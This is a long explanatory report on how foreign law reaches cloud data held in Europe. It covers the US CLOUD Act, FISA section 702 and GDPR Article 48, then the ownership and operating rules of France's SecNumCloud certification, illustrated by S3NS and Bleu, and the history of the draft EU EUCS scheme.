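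Until 2018, it was unclear whether an American warrant covered data abroad. The FBI had obtained a warrant for an email account whose contents Microsoft's Irish subsidiary stored in Ireland, and Microsoft objected that American courts had no power over data there. Microsoft lost at first but won on appeal, because American judges presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress intended otherwise. Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court, which left the Court nothing to decide. Two EU data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2019), describe the act in *Initial legal assessment of the impact of the US CLOUD Act* as clarifying that American authorities can demand data stored abroad from any provider under American jurisdiction.

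A provider now has to preserve, back up or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. The rule covers companies that offer storage or computing to the public or run communication services such as email, so the big cloud providers clearly fall under it. An airline with a website for its customers does not count as a computing service provider, and neither does a company that runs servers only for its own parent or subsidiary.

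The EU has since adopted a similar rule in its 2023 e-evidence regulation, which lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider directly to produce electronic evidence, wherever the data are stored. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, pointed this out to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). She also testified that the CLOUD Act allows no automatic or mass access, and that each request for content needs a judge's approval and probable cause to expect evidence of a serious crime.

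She is right that the Act does not permit mass access, but according to the Cologne scholars, a judge's approval is not always required. For content older than 180 days and for files in remote storage, an authority can also use a subpoena, which an agency can issue itself. The authority must notify the user first, but it can often get permission to delay that notice. In 2018 the Supreme Court required probable cause for phone location data but did not settle the standard for other kinds of data. The FBI can also demand customer and billing records, though not content, through "national security letters" that no judge reviews beforehand. It issued 11,158 of these in 2023.

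A provider has few grounds for challenging an order. The CLOUD Act lets it object that compliance would break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has signed a data-access agreement with the United States. By March 2025, only the United Kingdom and Australia had done so. The EU had negotiated but not reached an agreement, so a provider could not use this objection when an order conflicted with German or EU law. Even where an agreement exists, the court must also find that the interests of justice require cancelling the order.

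American courts have sometimes weighed foreign law without such an agreement. In a 1968 case, First National City Bank argued that producing records from Germany would expose it to civil liability there. The judges considered factors such as both countries' national interests and the hardship to the bank, and sided with the American investigators because the bank risked only civil liability. By that logic, a European ban backed by criminal penalties would carry more weight with an American judge.

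### Section 702 and its uncertain future

Section 702 lets American intelligence agencies target non-Americans whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The purpose must be to obtain "foreign intelligence information", which covers terrorism, weapons and espionage, but also anything about a foreign state that relates to American foreign affairs. The Cologne scholars think this last category leaves hardly any real limit.

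Under section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification once a year to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The certification describes the kinds of information they want and the procedures for collecting it. If the court approves it, they can direct providers to hand over data without a judge approving the individual targets. A provider can challenge a directive before the same court, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. Unlike the CLOUD Act, section 702 has no provision for objecting on the basis of foreign law.

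Congress widened the group of companies that must comply in 2024. Two years earlier, the operator of a cloud data centre had persuaded the court that it was not a "communication service provider" as the law then defined the term. The new definition adds any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which includes operators of cloud data centres. Congress exempted places such as hotels and restaurants, but the wording may still cover other small businesses that have a router, such as hairdressers.

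The 2024 renewal of section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress postponed the date and the section lapsed on 12 June. Collection has continued because directives stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and the Brennan Center, an American advocacy group, expects surveillance under it to be lawful until March 2027. Some lawmakers worried that providers might go to court instead of complying. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that advocates on all sides expect such challenges to fail. The same court upheld directives under an earlier expired law in 2008, which supports that expectation.

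If Congress does nothing, the agencies will then need a separate court order for each target, and each order will require probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Very few patients of the Frankfurt hospital would meet that test. But in November 2026, members of both parties wanted to restore section 702 before the new Congress took office. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, names the Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner among them. The main reform under discussion would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that users outside the United States would gain nothing from this.

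American agencies can also collect data abroad without asking a provider. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, permits this, and the National Security Agency has confirmed that it exploits weaknesses in telecommunications equipment. Rules on who owns a provider can't prevent this, but good security might, which is one reason the ordinary security requirements in a cloud certificate matter.

### Article 48 and the provider's conflict

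An American court might order the hospital's provider to produce patient files held in Frankfurt. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The provider might look for another legal basis in the GDPR, but the European data protection authorities see few possibilities, according to *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

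The provider may therefore have to break one law or the other. If it complies, a European data protection authority can take action against it, and if it refuses, the American court can punish it. C5's INQ criteria require the provider to check an order's legal basis, but they can't remove the conflict. The American investigators could avoid the conflict by using a treaty to ask the German authorities to obtain the files under German law. The CLOUD Act lets them bypass that procedure, which is usually slow.

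Article 48 also covers only personal data. The hospital's patient files clearly qualify, but a manufacturer's design drawings usually don't. The EU's Data Act has a separate rule for those.

Lawyers disagree about whether this conflict makes it unlawful to use an American provider. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) describes a German ruling that found it unlawful. The court reasoned that American authorities could demand any data the provider controlled, wherever it stored them, and that disclosure without an international agreement would violate Article 48. It therefore treated merely using the provider as an unlawful transfer. On that reasoning, European organisations could give an American provider almost no personal data.

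In July 2023, the European Commission decided that the United States offers adequate data protection under a new framework, and data transfers to the US can now rely on that decision. heise online cites three lawyers, Stefan Hessel, Christina Ziegler-Kiefer and Moritz Schneider, who think that organisations can still use Microsoft 365 lawfully. In their view, an abstract risk from American law does not make a provider unreliable unless someone proves systematic violations of European law. This seems the more workable position, but it rests partly on the Commission's decision, which the EU's Court of Justice could strike down. The court has already struck down two earlier frameworks, the second in 2020 because of section 702.

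### Who controls the data?

American courts disagree about what "control" means. Some ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain documents, and others ask whether it can get them in practice. In 1959, a federal appeals court held that a bank controls a branch's records if one of its officers can have them sent to the head office for any business purpose. The Cologne scholars conclude that a parent company controls its subsidiaries' data in the same way. A court could then order the parent to instruct the subsidiary, and could punish the parent if it refused. The inference from branches to subsidiaries is reasonable, but a subsidiary, unlike a branch, is a separate company whose managers have their own legal duties.

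AWS designed its European Sovereign Cloud partly for customers who worry about access from abroad. Mustafa Isik, the company's chief technologist for sovereign clouds, divides sovereignty into two parts in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (Help Net Security, 2026), a presentation sponsored by AWS. "Data sovereignty" covers where data reside and which operators can access them. "Operational sovereignty" covers whether the service can withstand disruptions and how independently and transparently it is run. Neither part covers who owns the provider or which courts can give orders to its parent company.

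AWS runs this cloud through German companies that Amazon owns. If the Cologne scholars are right about subsidiaries, an American court could order Amazon to have a customer's files produced in Germany. The scholars did not examine this cloud, and its design could make a difference. If nobody at the American parent has technical access and the German managers refuse to cooperate because disclosure would break EU law, a judge might accept that Amazon is unable to comply in practice, or might focus on its legal power to replace the managers. A customer can't know in advance which approach the judge would take.

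*Rechtlicher Rahmen für die Nutzung von Public-Cloud-Diensten in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), a report by the Swiss Federal Chancellery, seems more cautious about subsidiaries. It states that European subsidiaries of foreign companies are not directly, or not necessarily, subject to such laws. Both views can be correct, because in the Cologne scenario the court gives its order to the parent company.

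Microsoft has the same basic structure. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft's French subsidiary, under oath. The trade publication PPC Land reports that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French authorisation. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, quotes the company's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". This was big news in Europe, though it followed from the CLOUD Act, which had been law for seven years.

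American courts can also have jurisdiction over a European company that does business in the United States. Scrutinizer, a German software company, had no American office or staff and charged in euros, but it gained 156 American customers through its English-language website between 2014 and 2017. When an American company sued it, a federal appeals court held in 2018 that this business was enough for an American court to hear the case.

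Having a few American customers does not by itself oblige a European cloud provider to hand over everything it stores. Scrutinizer's American sales gave the court power over a dispute connected with those sales. An order for the Frankfurt hospital's files would have nothing to do with the provider's customers in Ohio. To hear cases on any subject, an American court needs much closer ties. An American subsidiary is not enough, as the Supreme Court's 2014 decision on the carmaker Daimler illustrates, but an office from which the European company itself does business could be. A company with a physical presence in the United States also has something to lose if it ignores an order. If a company has no American presence at all, the Cologne scholars find it hard to imagine how a court could enforce one.

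There is no American owner if a European company only licenses American software and runs it on its own servers. S3NS and Bleu in France follow this model with technology from Google and Microsoft. A software vendor usually has no right to its licensee's customer data, and its officers can't tell the licensee's employees what to do. An American court could still order the vendor to hand over customer data, but the vendor would normally have none to produce. If the vendor keeps remote access or can take data out through a software update, however, it may have control of the data in practice. American courts may also have some power over the European company itself if it sells in the United States.

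### How often it happens

Most of the public evidence on how often foreign authorities obtain data held in Europe comes from the providers. De Bilbao testified at the 2026 Assemblée nationale hearing, also under oath, that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities. AWS stated in 2025 that, since it began counting in 2020, no request had led it to give the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States.

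These are strong statements, and a false one could harm the companies. But de Bilbao's statement covers only the French public sector. Many national security letters also forbid the recipient to tell the person concerned, and the section 702 court works in secret, so an executive of a French subsidiary might not know about an order to the American parent.

American intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. This figure doesn't measure how often a directive concerned a European organisation's cloud data. The targets are all over the world, and the agencies select them by details such as an email address or phone number. Many could be users of ordinary consumer accounts.

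A low risk of disclosure may be acceptable to one customer but not to another. CNIL's *Cloud* (2024), a statement by the French data protection authority, describes the risk as generally limited, particularly for non-sensitive data. For large health databases, criminal records or data about children, the authority nevertheless recommends a provider subject only to European law. This is sensible because a single disclosure from a national health database, however unlikely, could affect millions of people, and nobody could undo it.

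### When encryption helps

Encryption works best against foreign orders when the provider never has the key. If the hospital encrypts its backups before uploading them and keeps the key in its own building, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. The messaging service Signal works on a similar principle. When an American grand jury demanded information about an account in October 2026, Signal could supply only when the user had created the account and last connected. The hospital would have to guard its key well, because the provider couldn't restore the backups without it.

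A legal opinion published by the Swiss canton of Bern concludes that a public authority may store personal data with an American provider only if the authority encrypts the data and manages the keys itself. This applies even if the servers are in Switzerland.

The Cologne scholars think that a provider without the key probably has no "control" over the readable data, so the duty to disclose would not apply. But they warn that American companies must preserve evidence if they know that a court may need it, and that a provider with frequent requests might face fines if it made compliance impossible. The warning seems somewhat overstated for customer-held keys, because a provider that never had a key has not destroyed any evidence, and the scholars leave open whether a general duty to store data exists. The risk would be greater for a provider that gave up its access after an investigation had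 begun.

Customer-held keys help less once the hospital processes its records in the cloud, because ordinary software can't look up a patient by name or add up a bill while the data is encrypted. The records are therefore decrypted in the virtual machine's memory, which the provider could in principle copy because it runs the hardware. With hosted email and other ready-made software, the provider's own programs normally read the data, for example to filter spam or search old messages. Some forms of encryption allow calculations on encrypted data, but they are still too slow for most everyday software.

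Where the customer keeps its encryption key also matters. Many providers let customers create their own keys but store them in the provider's key service. This protects data on a stolen disk but helps less against a court order, because the provider's systems can still use the key. A customer that keeps the key on its own device, and makes the provider's software request it each time, can cut off access, but until it does, the software works with readable data. Confidential computing can also shield data in memory from the provider, though the customer then has to trust the chip maker.

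### Losing the service instead of the data

American law can also force a provider to stop serving a customer, usually through sanctions, which forbid American companies to do business with listed people and organisations. The customer notices the loss of service at once, even if nobody has looked at its data, whereas it may never learn of a secret disclosure order, which leaves the service running.

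The best-known European example concerns the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The US government imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts can be true, because a provider can disconnect one official and continue to serve the institution. The case shows that an official in Europe can lose a working account after a US government decision, but not that Microsoft shut down the court's email, as people sometimes claim.

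A 2024 report by the EU's telecommunications regulators, cited in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025), lists the possible disruption of foreign cloud services and unlawful access to data as separate risks.

Customer-held keys don't protect against withdrawal, because a provider can switch off a server without being able to read the data on it. A recent copy of the data with another provider does help, as long as the customer also has software that can use it. A European company that runs licensed American software on its own servers could keep operating for a while if the vendor cut it off, but it would stop receiving security updates. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft was working with European partners on arrangements to keep essential services available in such situations. A customer would still need to find out how long its service could run without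 Microsoft's help.

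## What does SecNumCloud require, and can a service built on American technology qualify?

A cloud service built on American technology can qualify for SecNumCloud. In December 2025, ANSSI qualified a service that runs on Google's cloud software and is operated by S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales. The French rules allow foreign technology as long as a European company operates it and the foreign supplier can't access the data. These conditions should make it very hard for an American court to obtain customers' files through Google, but they do much less to reduce the service's dependence on Google for updates.

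### What ANSSI approves

Providers could first apply for SecNumCloud under a version dated December 2016. The current version, 3.2 of March 2022, mainly added protection from non-EU law. ANSSI borrowed the structure of ISO/IEC 27001, a security standard that C5 also refers to, but added its own requirements and does not treat SecNumCloud and ISO/IEC 27001 as equivalent.

SecNumCloud has more than 360 requirements, according to Wimi (2026), a French maker of collaboration software. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, cited 1,200 checkpoints in sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). Both figures can be right, because evaluators may run several checks per requirement.

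ANSSI now publishes the grid of checks used in the evaluation. *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, a page by LSTI, one of the evaluation centres, explains that the centre records its findings, any failures and references to the evidence in the grid, and ANSSI analyses the result before it decides. Applicants used to see the grid only after ANSSI had accepted their application, and the depth of the checks surprised some of them. They can now assess themselves before applying.

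The rules also require hands-on testing. Auditors examine the service's configuration and try to break into the interfaces customers use to administer it. For a software service, they also attack the end users' interface and read the source code of security functions such as login. If the provider makes a major change that could affect security, it must commission another independent review.

A provider chooses which services to submit for SecNumCloud qualification and must meet every requirement for those services. The French provider OVHcloud (2026) announced its third qualification, for a public cloud platform, in September 2026. The first two cover dedicated servers and a service based on VMware, an American virtualisation product. The company's other services are not qualified.

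ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) qualifies a single service, "Cloud de confiance S3NS", as infrastructure, platform and containers for three years. It also attests that the service offers protection from non-EU law, a statement that a C5 report does not contain.

### Who may own the provider

Section 19.6 sets out the rules on foreign law in six clauses. Clause (a) requires the provider to have its registered seat, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state. This excludes Swiss and British companies but allows a German or Italian company to apply, although it must offer its interface and first-level support in French.

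Clause (b) limits foreign shareholdings. A company counts as foreign if its seat, central administration or main establishment is outside the EU. No foreign company may hold more than 24% of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all of them together may hold no more than 39%. Neither a contract nor the provider's articles of association may give foreign shareholders a veto or the right to appoint most of the members of a governing body.

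| Foreign shareholders | Largest holding | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with 20% and 18% | 20% | 38% | Pass |
| Two, with 24% and 15% | 24% | 39% | Pass, with nothing to spare |
| One, with 25% | 25% | 25% | Fail: over the individual cap |
| Three, with 15% each | 15% | 45% | Fail: over the joint cap |
| One, with 10% and a contractual veto | 10% | 10% | Fail: veto |
| One, with 20% of the capital and 30% of the votes | 30% of votes | 30% of votes | Fail: over the individual cap |

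The ban on vetoes stops a small shareholder from having influence out of proportion to its stake, but it doesn't cover influence that comes from company law. In a French public limited company, changes to the articles of association need two thirds of the votes cast, so foreign shareholders with 39% could block a change if they voted together. This is probably harmless, since blocking a change to the articles doesn't give anyone access to customers' files.

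For providers listed on a stock exchange, only foreign shareholders that have made a formal declaration under the French Commercial Code count toward the ownership limits. A shareholder must make this declaration once its stake passes 5%, so ten American funds with 4.5% each could own 45% of the company without any of their shares counting. The exception is practical, because a listed company can't easily keep track of every small investor, and scattered funds are unlikely to run the company together. But it also allows a qualified provider to be majority foreign-owned.

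### Indirect holdings

The caps apply to shares held "directly or indirectly". Without that phrase, an American company could buy a large stake through its Irish subsidiary, which has its seat in the EU. The rulebook gives no method for calculating an indirect holding, and whether a provider stays within the caps can depend on the method used.

Suppose an American company owns 60% of a French holding company, which owns 30% of the provider. Multiplying the two percentages gives the American company an 18% stake in the provider, which is within the limit. A second method attributes the holding company's entire 30% stake to the American company because it controls the holding company, and that puts it over the limit. The second method seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since the American company can decide how the holding company votes all of its shares.

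Multiplication is sometimes the stricter method. If the American company owns 35% of the holding company, a European family owns the other 65%, and the holding company owns the whole provider, multiplication gives the American company an indirect stake of 35%, and the provider fails. Under the control method, the American company has no indirect stake, because the family controls the holding company.

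For foreign suppliers, section 19.6 uses the definition of control in French company law, which presumes that a shareholder has control if it has more than 40% of the votes and no other shareholder has more. ANSSI might use the same definition for shareholders. A provider with a complicated ownership structure would be wise to ask ANSSI before paying for an evaluation.

The caps also refer only to entities with a seat or establishment, so on a literal reading they do not cover an American who buys 30% of the shares in their own name. ANSSI could still object, because it separately judges whether it can trust a supplier.

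### What foreign suppliers may and may not do

Clause (c) allows S3NS to use Google's technology. A provider may use the services of a non-EU company, or of a European company controlled by one. But that company must not have the technical means to obtain the data in the service, even if it promises not to look at it.

The clause covers customers' own data and technical data that contains information about them, such as logs, user directories and access settings. Software vendors often collect crash reports or connect remotely to repair a fault, and either could reveal who a customer is and what it does. The provider has to block such connections or make sure they carry no information about customers.

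Clause (d) deals with the risk that a supplier stops supplying. Any outside company that helps run the service must either be SecNumCloud-qualified for its part or leave the provider with *operating autonomy*, which means the provider can keep the service going with its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. The clause applies to European suppliers as well as American ones.

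Many suppliers are easy to replace. If the firm that maintains the cooling in a data centre goes bankrupt, other firms can do the work. But only Google can sell Google's cloud software, so S3NS has to rely on its own skills. The clause doesn't specify how long the provider must be able to continue alone. A provider that could manage for three months and one that could manage for five years might both satisfy it, though their customers would be in very different positions.

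Clause (e) requires the service to respect fundamental rights and EU values such as democracy and the rule of law. In assessing this, ANSSI may consider the provider's links with a foreign government or public body. The clause is much vaguer than the percentage caps, but it could matter for a company that stays within them and still takes instructions from a foreign state.

Under clause (f), the provider must formally tell customers within a month about any legal, organisational or technical change that might affect its compliance with section 19.6. So if an American fund increases its stake from 20% to 25% on 1 March, customers may not hear of it until the end of the month.

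### Location and the service agreement

Section 19.2 of SecNumCloud contains the location rules described in the opening section, which cover technical data as well as customers' own data. The exception for support staff outside the EU is narrow, because ANSSI defines support as diagnosing customers' problems, by default without access to their data. If the provider has to intervene in the system to solve the problem, the work counts as administration and must be done from the EU.

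*SecNumCloud 3.2.a*, the American think tank ITIF's English version of the 2021 draft, gives an idea of what such an intervention involves. Under the draft, the provider needed the customer's explicit consent, and the person who looked at the data had to be in the EU. If that person had not passed the provider's background checks, a colleague who had needed to watch in real time and be able to stop each action. The provider had to withdraw the access afterwards.

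SecNumCloud requires the *service agreement*, a contract under the law of an EU member state, to set out each side's obligations and anything the provider excludes from its responsibility. In C5, by contrast, the customer's duties are in a list that the provider writes for the auditor. The SecNumCloud agreement must also state whether the provider backs up data automatically. If the provider doesn't, it must warn the customer and explain what to do.

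Customers still have to configure much of their security themselves. In separate advice on sensitive systems in the cloud, ANSSI gives the examples of network filtering and access control, so that only authorised people can reach the administration interfaces. A qualified provider can't prevent a customer from leaving such an interface open to the internet.

The terms allow the customer to complain to ANSSI about the service and to leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification. The customer can take its data with it in a documented format, and the provider must give 21 days' notice before erasing what remains. But after the American fund has bought its 25%, the customer may have to wait for ANSSI to withdraw the qualification before it can leave without penalty.

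### S3NS and Google's software

S3NS has its headquarters in Paris, so it meets clause (a). It describes itself as a Thales subsidiary "in partnership with Google Cloud", while *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an entry in the online directory Cloud Landscape, calls it a joint venture with Google Cloud from 2022. If Google owns shares in S3NS, it must hold no more than 24% and have neither a veto nor control of the board, because otherwise ANSSI could not have qualified the service.

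To meet the rule on technical access, S3NS runs Google's software on its own infrastructure, which Cloud Landscape describes as physically and logically separate from Google's worldwide cloud. Google therefore has no connection through which it could fetch customers' files. All the staff are French nationals, according to Cloud Landscape, although SecNumCloud doesn't require this.

Updates are harder to separate, because Google writes them and S3NS has to install them on machines that hold customers' data. Updates arrive every day because a cloud provider offers a large catalogue of software as well as the underlying infrastructure. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that S3NS's French teams have access to the source code and can inspect, test and verify each update before it goes live. He conceded that reading code doesn't reveal every vulnerability.

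An American authority might therefore try to make Google hide a back door in an update. This would be much harder than getting data through an ordinary disclosure order. Google would have to write the back door, S3NS's reviewers would have to miss it, and the data would have to leave an isolated system whose outgoing traffic the provider must monitor. The risk remains, but it is much smaller than with a service Google runs itself. Strubel pointed out that S3NS checks Google's updates far more carefully than French ministries check Microsoft's, which their office computers install almost automatically.

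### Bleu and Microsoft's software

Bleu follows the same model with Microsoft 365 and Azure. Orange Business describes it as a joint venture that Orange and Capgemini created in January 2024. Each owns half, so Microsoft holds no shares. The rule on indirect holdings still matters because both parents are listed companies with investors from around the world. If an American fund owned 6% of Capgemini, its indirect stake in Bleu would be half that, or 3%, far below the cap.

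*Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported that Bleu opened for general use in October 2026 with several dozen services and planned to have about a hundred by the end of the year. Its qualification has taken longer than expected. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* gave the first half of 2026 as the expected date. Thinkproject, a software company that plans to run its products on both Bleu and S3NS, later expected Bleu to qualify by the end of that year.

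Strubel testified in April 2026 that S3NS was the only qualified service of this "hybrid" kind. ANSSI's approval of a service built on one American technology doesn't extend to services built on another, so Bleu has to show separately that Microsoft can't access its data. This may take more work for Microsoft 365 than for rented machines, since email and document software constantly processes readable content.

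Some customers have chosen services that ANSSI was still evaluating. The electricity company EDF, for example, chose both S3NS and Bleu. It keeps almost 80% of its data in its own data centres, which the two services are meant to complement. A company that chooses a service this early risks ANSSI refusing the qualification or requiring changes.

### What happens when the updates stop?

Critics of the hybrid services object that a European company can own the servers and employ all the staff but still depend on an American company for the product. If the US government banned Google from supplying S3NS with updates, attackers would soon find unrepaired weaknesses. According to Strubel, 50,000 software vulnerabilities become public each year. S3NS can read Google's source code, but repairing all of it without Google would take much more work.

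Licences are part of the problem too. Abilian, a French open-source software company, scored S3NS against the European Commission's sovereignty criteria and concluded that the platform could run for a time on a licensed copy of the software while S3NS looked for alternatives, but that dependence on Google limits its autonomy. It reached a similar conclusion about Bleu, which depends on Microsoft for its core software and updates. Abilian has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but ANSSI's director agrees with much of it. He told the inquiry that Europe's position would quickly become untenable if it lost access to updates, and that nobody currently has a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology.

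Strubel disagrees that this sets S3NS apart. He called the term "hybrid" misleading, because every SecNumCloud service relies to some degree on non-European operating systems, databases or virtualisation software. OVHcloud's qualified VMware service is an example. Refusing to qualify S3NS would therefore not have freed French customers from American software.

This is a good reply, but the degree of dependence matters. A provider that uses one American database can replace it, perhaps over a year or two. S3NS would have to replace most of its platform, and its customers would have to rewrite whatever they had built on services specific to Google. ANSSI advises customers to agree on a reversibility clause so that they can move to another technology. Customers could use such a clause to get their data out, but they would still have to do that rewriting.

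Strubel thinks a "kill switch", a sudden shutdown on a foreign government's orders, isn't a risk at S3NS because Google doesn't take part in its daily operations. With SecNumCloud, such an order would gradually weaken a service's security instead of shutting it down immediately, so a hospital or ministry would have time to move to another service.

### What a qualification guarantees

Strubel described SecNumCloud as a solid guarantee against extraterritorial access to data and against a foreign kill switch. However, he said that it relies on the provider to protect data from third parties and doesn't protect data from the provider itself. He considers confidential computing neither reliable nor widely usable enough to remove the need to trust the provider, which is why the rules require a European one.

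But Section 19.6 doesn't prohibit a European provider from having subsidiaries, offices or customers in the United States. OVHcloud has customers in more than 140 countries and a subsidiary in the United States, and Thales and Capgemini do a lot of business there. As the last section explained, a subsidiary alone doesn't put everything its European parent stores within reach of American courts, but it does give the parent American business it could lose.

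A provider qualified under SecNumCloud may still face risks from non-EU laws that aim to collect customers' data without their consent, and it must list these residual risks. Customers can ask to see its assessment of the risks from non-EU law, and the service agreement must tell them so. An organisation with very sensitive data should ask for the assessment, because it may be the only document that covers its provider's particular exposure.

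Under ANSSI's rulebook, a SecNumCloud qualification doesn't mean the provider may hold classified defence information, and it doesn't replace the separate rules for health data or for documents marked "Diffusion Restreinte", a French category of restricted information. SecNumCloud is meant for data whose compromise would have significant consequences for the customer. Its level of security is high, but not the highest the French state uses.

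### Who has to use it

The French government began with its "cloud au centre" (cloud at the centre) doctrine of July 2021, a circular that made the cloud the normal choice for state IT and required sensitive data to be protected from non-EU law. Such circulars bind ministries but lack the force of a statute. The government repeated the message in another circular in February 2026. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the 2026 circular ranks digital sovereignty second among the aims of public IT purchasing, after operational performance.

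Parliament put the duty into law in May 2024, in article 31 of the act on securing and regulating the digital space (the SREN law). It applies to state administrations, state operators (public bodies that carry out tasks for the government) and certain public interest groups when they put particularly sensitive data on a private company's cloud. Broadly, data are particularly sensitive if the law protects them as secret or the state needs them for its essential tasks, and if a breach could endanger public order, safety, health, life or intellectual property.

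The article needed a decree to take full effect, and the government took almost two years to issue it. Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* reports that the decree of 14 April 2026 came into force three days later. The decree names six public interest groups, including the digital health agency and a centre that gives researchers secure access to data. According to LSTI, it makes use of SecNumCloud services enforceable for certain sensitive state data. Boero's *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud* (2026) reports that a ministerial order imposing the framework followed in late August. Until Bleu is qualified, a ministry covered by these rules can't use it for such data.

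Strubel testified that operators of vital infrastructure, such as power grids, must also use a SecNumCloud-qualified service if they put a critical information system in the cloud. According to LSTI, the same applies to platforms that handle electronic invoices for French companies, if they rent cloud hosting. Article 31 does not cover local authorities, but the Senate has rewritten a bill to extend it to them, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale.

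The duties on public bodies are a barrier to the French market for foreign providers, so SecNumCloud also attracts objections under world trade rules.

### How many services, how long and at what cost

In early December 2026, roughly fifteen services from about a dozen providers appear to be qualified. TelcoTitans' *Chief Trust Officer on Orange Business' 'gold' standard for secure cloud services* counted nine qualified providers in mid-2025. S3NS qualified in December 2025, the French provider Numspot in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification*, 2026), and Free Pro, a subsidiary of the telecoms group Iliad, on 1 December 2026. OVHcloud has three qualified services and Orange Business has two, the second of which is covered in Le Monde Informatique's *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud*. The estimate assumes that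 no qualification has lapsed, so buyers should check ANSSI's catalogue.

Free Pro needed more than two years to qualify its private cloud, according to Boero's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (2026). S3NS received its qualification about three years after its creation, and Bleu was still waiting after more than two and a half years. The figures for S3NS and Bleu overstate the length of the procedure because they include the time it took to build the services. Still, they suggest that a provider starting today shouldn't count on sales to ministries before around 2028.

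There is little public evidence on cost. ANSSI refers applicants to the evaluation centres for prices and timetables. LSTI reports that the published grid requires more audit time than its own earlier method did, which probably makes the evaluation more expensive. The provider also has to pay for EU-based administration, separate systems and enough skilled staff to operate without its suppliers, and these may well cost more than the evaluation. Providers will pass some of these costs on to customers. Strubel expects European solutions to be more expensive and considers the extra cost a worthwhile investment.

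A small software company can reduce the work by renting infrastructure that is already qualified. Outscale's *SecNumCloud 3.2, the Security Visa from ANSSI* explains that a software publisher can then have only its own software evaluated. This resembles the carve-out in CenterDevice's C5 audit, but there are far fewer hosts to choose from. Under SecNumCloud, CenterDevice would have to leave AWS for another host or show that AWS had no technical means of obtaining its own customers' documents.

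## How did sovereignty requirements enter and leave the draft EU scheme?

The first public draft of EUCS, from December 2020, required providers to disclose their locations and the law that applied, but set no limits on either. ENISA later added sovereignty requirements at the Commission's request. The May 2023 draft would have barred providers under non-EU control from obtaining the top certificate. The March 2024 draft dropped that rule and went back to requiring disclosure. The EU has not adopted any of these drafts.

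### The 2019 request and the first draft

The Commission asked ENISA for a cloud certification scheme on 9 December 2019. According to Eckhardt and Hoffmann, the Commission wanted to replace a patchwork of national standards and encourage more organisations to use the cloud. CSPCERT, a working group that had already drawn up a certification framework, welcomed the request in *Next milestone achieved* (2019).

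ENISA launched its own working group in March 2020. It had 20 members from industry, including cloud providers, customers and assessment bodies, and about 12 participants from accreditation bodies and member states. The group drew heavily on C5 and SecNumCloud.

The draft scheme that ENISA published on 22 December 2020 had the three assurance levels of the Cybersecurity Act (ENISA, 2020). ENISA stressed that the scheme should not restrict where providers store data or which law applies. At the "high" level, providers also had to document where their support staff worked, and this information was to be published with the certificate. This reliance on disclosure was close to C5's approach. SecNumCloud did not yet have its rules on foreign law.

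Inside Privacy's *The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity publishes a draft certification scheme* explains that the draft set conditions for converting German and French credentials into EU certificates. Existing national credentials would have stayed valid until they expired, but the EU scheme would eventually have replaced both national schemes.

### How the immunity requirements came in

Bômont reports that after the public consultation, the Commission asked ENISA to ensure that data at the highest level would not fall under non-EU jurisdictions. It is unclear exactly when ENISA first wrote this into a draft. Eckhardt and Hoffmann date the first specific requirements to May 2023, but seven governments were already opposing them in July 2022.

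The document history in ENISA's *EUCS* (2023), draft V1.0.319, supports the earlier date. It lists fourteen versions after the first public one. The last entry, dated 5 May 2023, mentions updates to "PUA", ENISA's abbreviation for protection against unlawful access, so an earlier version probably contained these requirements too. ENISA marked several of the versions in between as limited releases or as drafts for review by the Commission or the working group, which lends some support to the complaint American industry associations made in June 2022 that the process lacked transparency.

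### Four levels in the May 2023 draft

The Cybersecurity Act allows only three assurance levels, but a scheme may divide one of them into several *evaluation levels*. ENISA used this option to split "high" in two.

| Evaluation level | Assurance level | Suitable for | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-EL1 | Basic | Non-critical data and systems | One person with limited skills who repeats a known attack |
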